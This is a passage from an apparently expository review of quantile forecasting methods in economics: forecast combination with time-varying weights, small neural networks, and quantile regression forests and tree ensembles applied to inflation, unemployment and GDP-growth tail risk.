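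Kobayashi and colleagues do so with a quantile regression whose predictors are the other models' forecasts:

$$\hat q_t=\theta_{0,t}+\sum_j\theta_{j,t}\,\hat q_{j,t}.$$

The weights may be negative and needn't add up to one. The prior starts them at equal values, so in the early quarters the method shrinks toward a simple average.

One study combined four quantile regressions with drifting coefficients to forecast US consumer price inflation. The smallest used only past inflation, and the others added long-run inflation expectations, labour market slack, import prices and further lags. The study set the weights using forecasts for 1998 to early 2013, and scored forecasts from the second quarter of 2014 to the end of 2019.

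For forecasts one year ahead, the combination had the lowest cumulative loss in the second half of that period, whether the score emphasised the left tail, the right tail or neither. For forecasts one quarter ahead, it led for most of the period on the unweighted and right-tail scores, but on the left-tail score it finished about level with three of the four components. The combination gave most of its weight to two of the models.

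These 23 quarters should contain only about one outcome below a 5% quantile, so the ranking in the tails is fragile. Noise in the estimated weights could also make the forecasts less accurate. Estimating five coefficients from 61 forecasts without a prior would raise the expected loss at the 5% quantile by about 18%. The US scores don't include an equal-weighted average, so they don't show whether the estimated weights did better than equal ones.

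In a second application, to GDP growth in many countries, Kobayashi and colleagues let the countries' model weights share common factors. They report that this version held up especially well during the pandemic, when it shifted weight between models.

### Neural networks and forests

All the large quantile models so far are linear unless a researcher adds nonlinear terms by hand, and Prüser and Huber gained little from adding them except in crises. A neural network learns such terms from the data. The networks that Chi and colleagues used form a few weighted sums of the 130 predictors, multiply the negative sums by a number between 0 and 1, and combine the results into a forecast. If that number is 1, the model is linear. They tried up to two layers of two, four or eight sums, with a ridge penalty on all the weights.

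The next table shows how far each model type's loss from 2000 onward was above or below that of the historical quantile when forecasting monthly changes in unemployment. Each type uses the complexity index that scored best on 1980–1999 data.

| τ | Historical quantile | Neural network | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80.7 | −0.1 | −6.0 |
| 0.25 | 54.4 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.50 | 54.0 | −2.5 | −3.8 |
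| 0.75 | 61.6 | −7.3 | −7.7 |
| 0.90 | 79.6 | −19.9 | −17.1 |
| 0.95 | 95.6 | −16.6 | −27.0 |

The network did clearly better only at the 90% quantile. Its shortfall at the 95% quantile looks like the result of an unlucky choice of complexity. Index values of 0.1 and 0.2 were almost tied on the earlier data, and with 0.2 the network would have gained 27.5 points, about the same as the linear model. When Chi and colleagues made the network linear and kept all the other settings the same, its forecasts hardly changed.

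Without shrinkage, the flexible models forecast worse than the linear model. At the highest complexity, the network's loss at the median was 27 points above that of the historical quantile, compared with 7 points for the linear model. These were small networks forecasting one month ahead, so the results provide little evidence about larger networks or longer horizons.

A quantile regression forest grows many decision trees, each of which groups past quarters by whether predictors exceed certain thresholds. To make a forecast, it gives the most weight to the past quarters that most often fall in the same groups as the present one, then takes the weighted 5% quantile of the outcomes that followed. The forecast can never lie outside the range of past outcomes, which prevents absurd values but also means the forest can't predict a collapse worse than any in its data. In *Comparison of Models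 for Growth-at-Risk Forecasting*, forests and quantile regressions seemed to predict US growth risk equally well.

The regression-tree model in the 11-country study instead adds up 250 very simple trees. A prior again keeps the model simple, putting over 80% of its probability on trees with only two or three end points. Trees improved the forecasts most in the right tail. In the left tail one quarter ahead, a linear model with foreign data and the common factor did about as well as the trees. For the United States, Clark and colleagues found that financial conditions had clearly nonlinear effects on the low quantiles of growth and nearly linear ones near the centre. Yet the United States was the only country where their best model did not improve the left-tail forecast one quarter ahead.
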